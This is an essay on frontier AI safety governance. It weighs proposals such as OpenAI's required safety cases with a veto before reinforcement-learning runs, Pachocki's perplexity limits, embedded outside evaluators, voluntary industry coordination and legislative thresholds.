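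Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described pacing as developers giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they had to. Axios doubted that market pressure would always allow this. Her description sets no number of weeks, so without a standard written in advance, "enough time" can come to mean whatever time the company is willing to take.

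### Proposals for a coordinated pace

Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", which called for more coordination. Anthropic later said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for companies to pace development together. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company was following its rules, but those rules would still need to specify when to stop.

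The same month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-backed argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration because models develop unexpected complexity at each new level of ability.

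Several senior managers, who might include a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that safety would count in the performance reviews of managers responsible for a run, and that training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

This would restore a trigger fixed in advance, though the trigger would be a stage of training instead of a multiple of compute. It would also reverse the default of the 2023 scheme, because training would stop unless the managers approved the case. But the company would still decide what counted as a frontier run and whether the argument was good enough, and all the reviewers would work for it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines covered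 only reinforcement learning. They would therefore not have applied to pretraining or deployment. By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that the new requirements were slowing its releases.

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki revived the idea of a numerical trigger in an essay on perplexity limits. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he feared that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, faster than safety work could keep up. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that he gave no value or date for the first limit.

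Such a limit would be the closest successor to Anthropic's original scheme, but it would be hard to check. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI published its own figures as a first step, but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits.

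In the same proposal for shared standards, OpenAI argued against simply slowing down. It said that AI is already helping with science, medicine and defence against cyberattacks, that commercial competition keeps power from becoming concentrated, and that countries have a growing interest in leading the field. These are good reasons to avoid an open-ended halt, since a long delay would hold back these benefits, but they count for less against a short delay with a clear condition for ending it. Giving defenders access first, as OpenAI did with Astra, also partly answers the cyber-defence argument.

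Companies were also beginning to coordinate voluntarily. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could in principle agree on a limit and a way to measure it. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord in September, but it relies on self-regulation and has no legal force.

Lehane (2026) had asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national rules based on capabilities, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Amodei's November proposal went further on enforcement by letting regulators block training. Such a law could take the decision to continue training away from the company, but lawmakers would still have to choose the threshold and give the regulator enough access to measure it.
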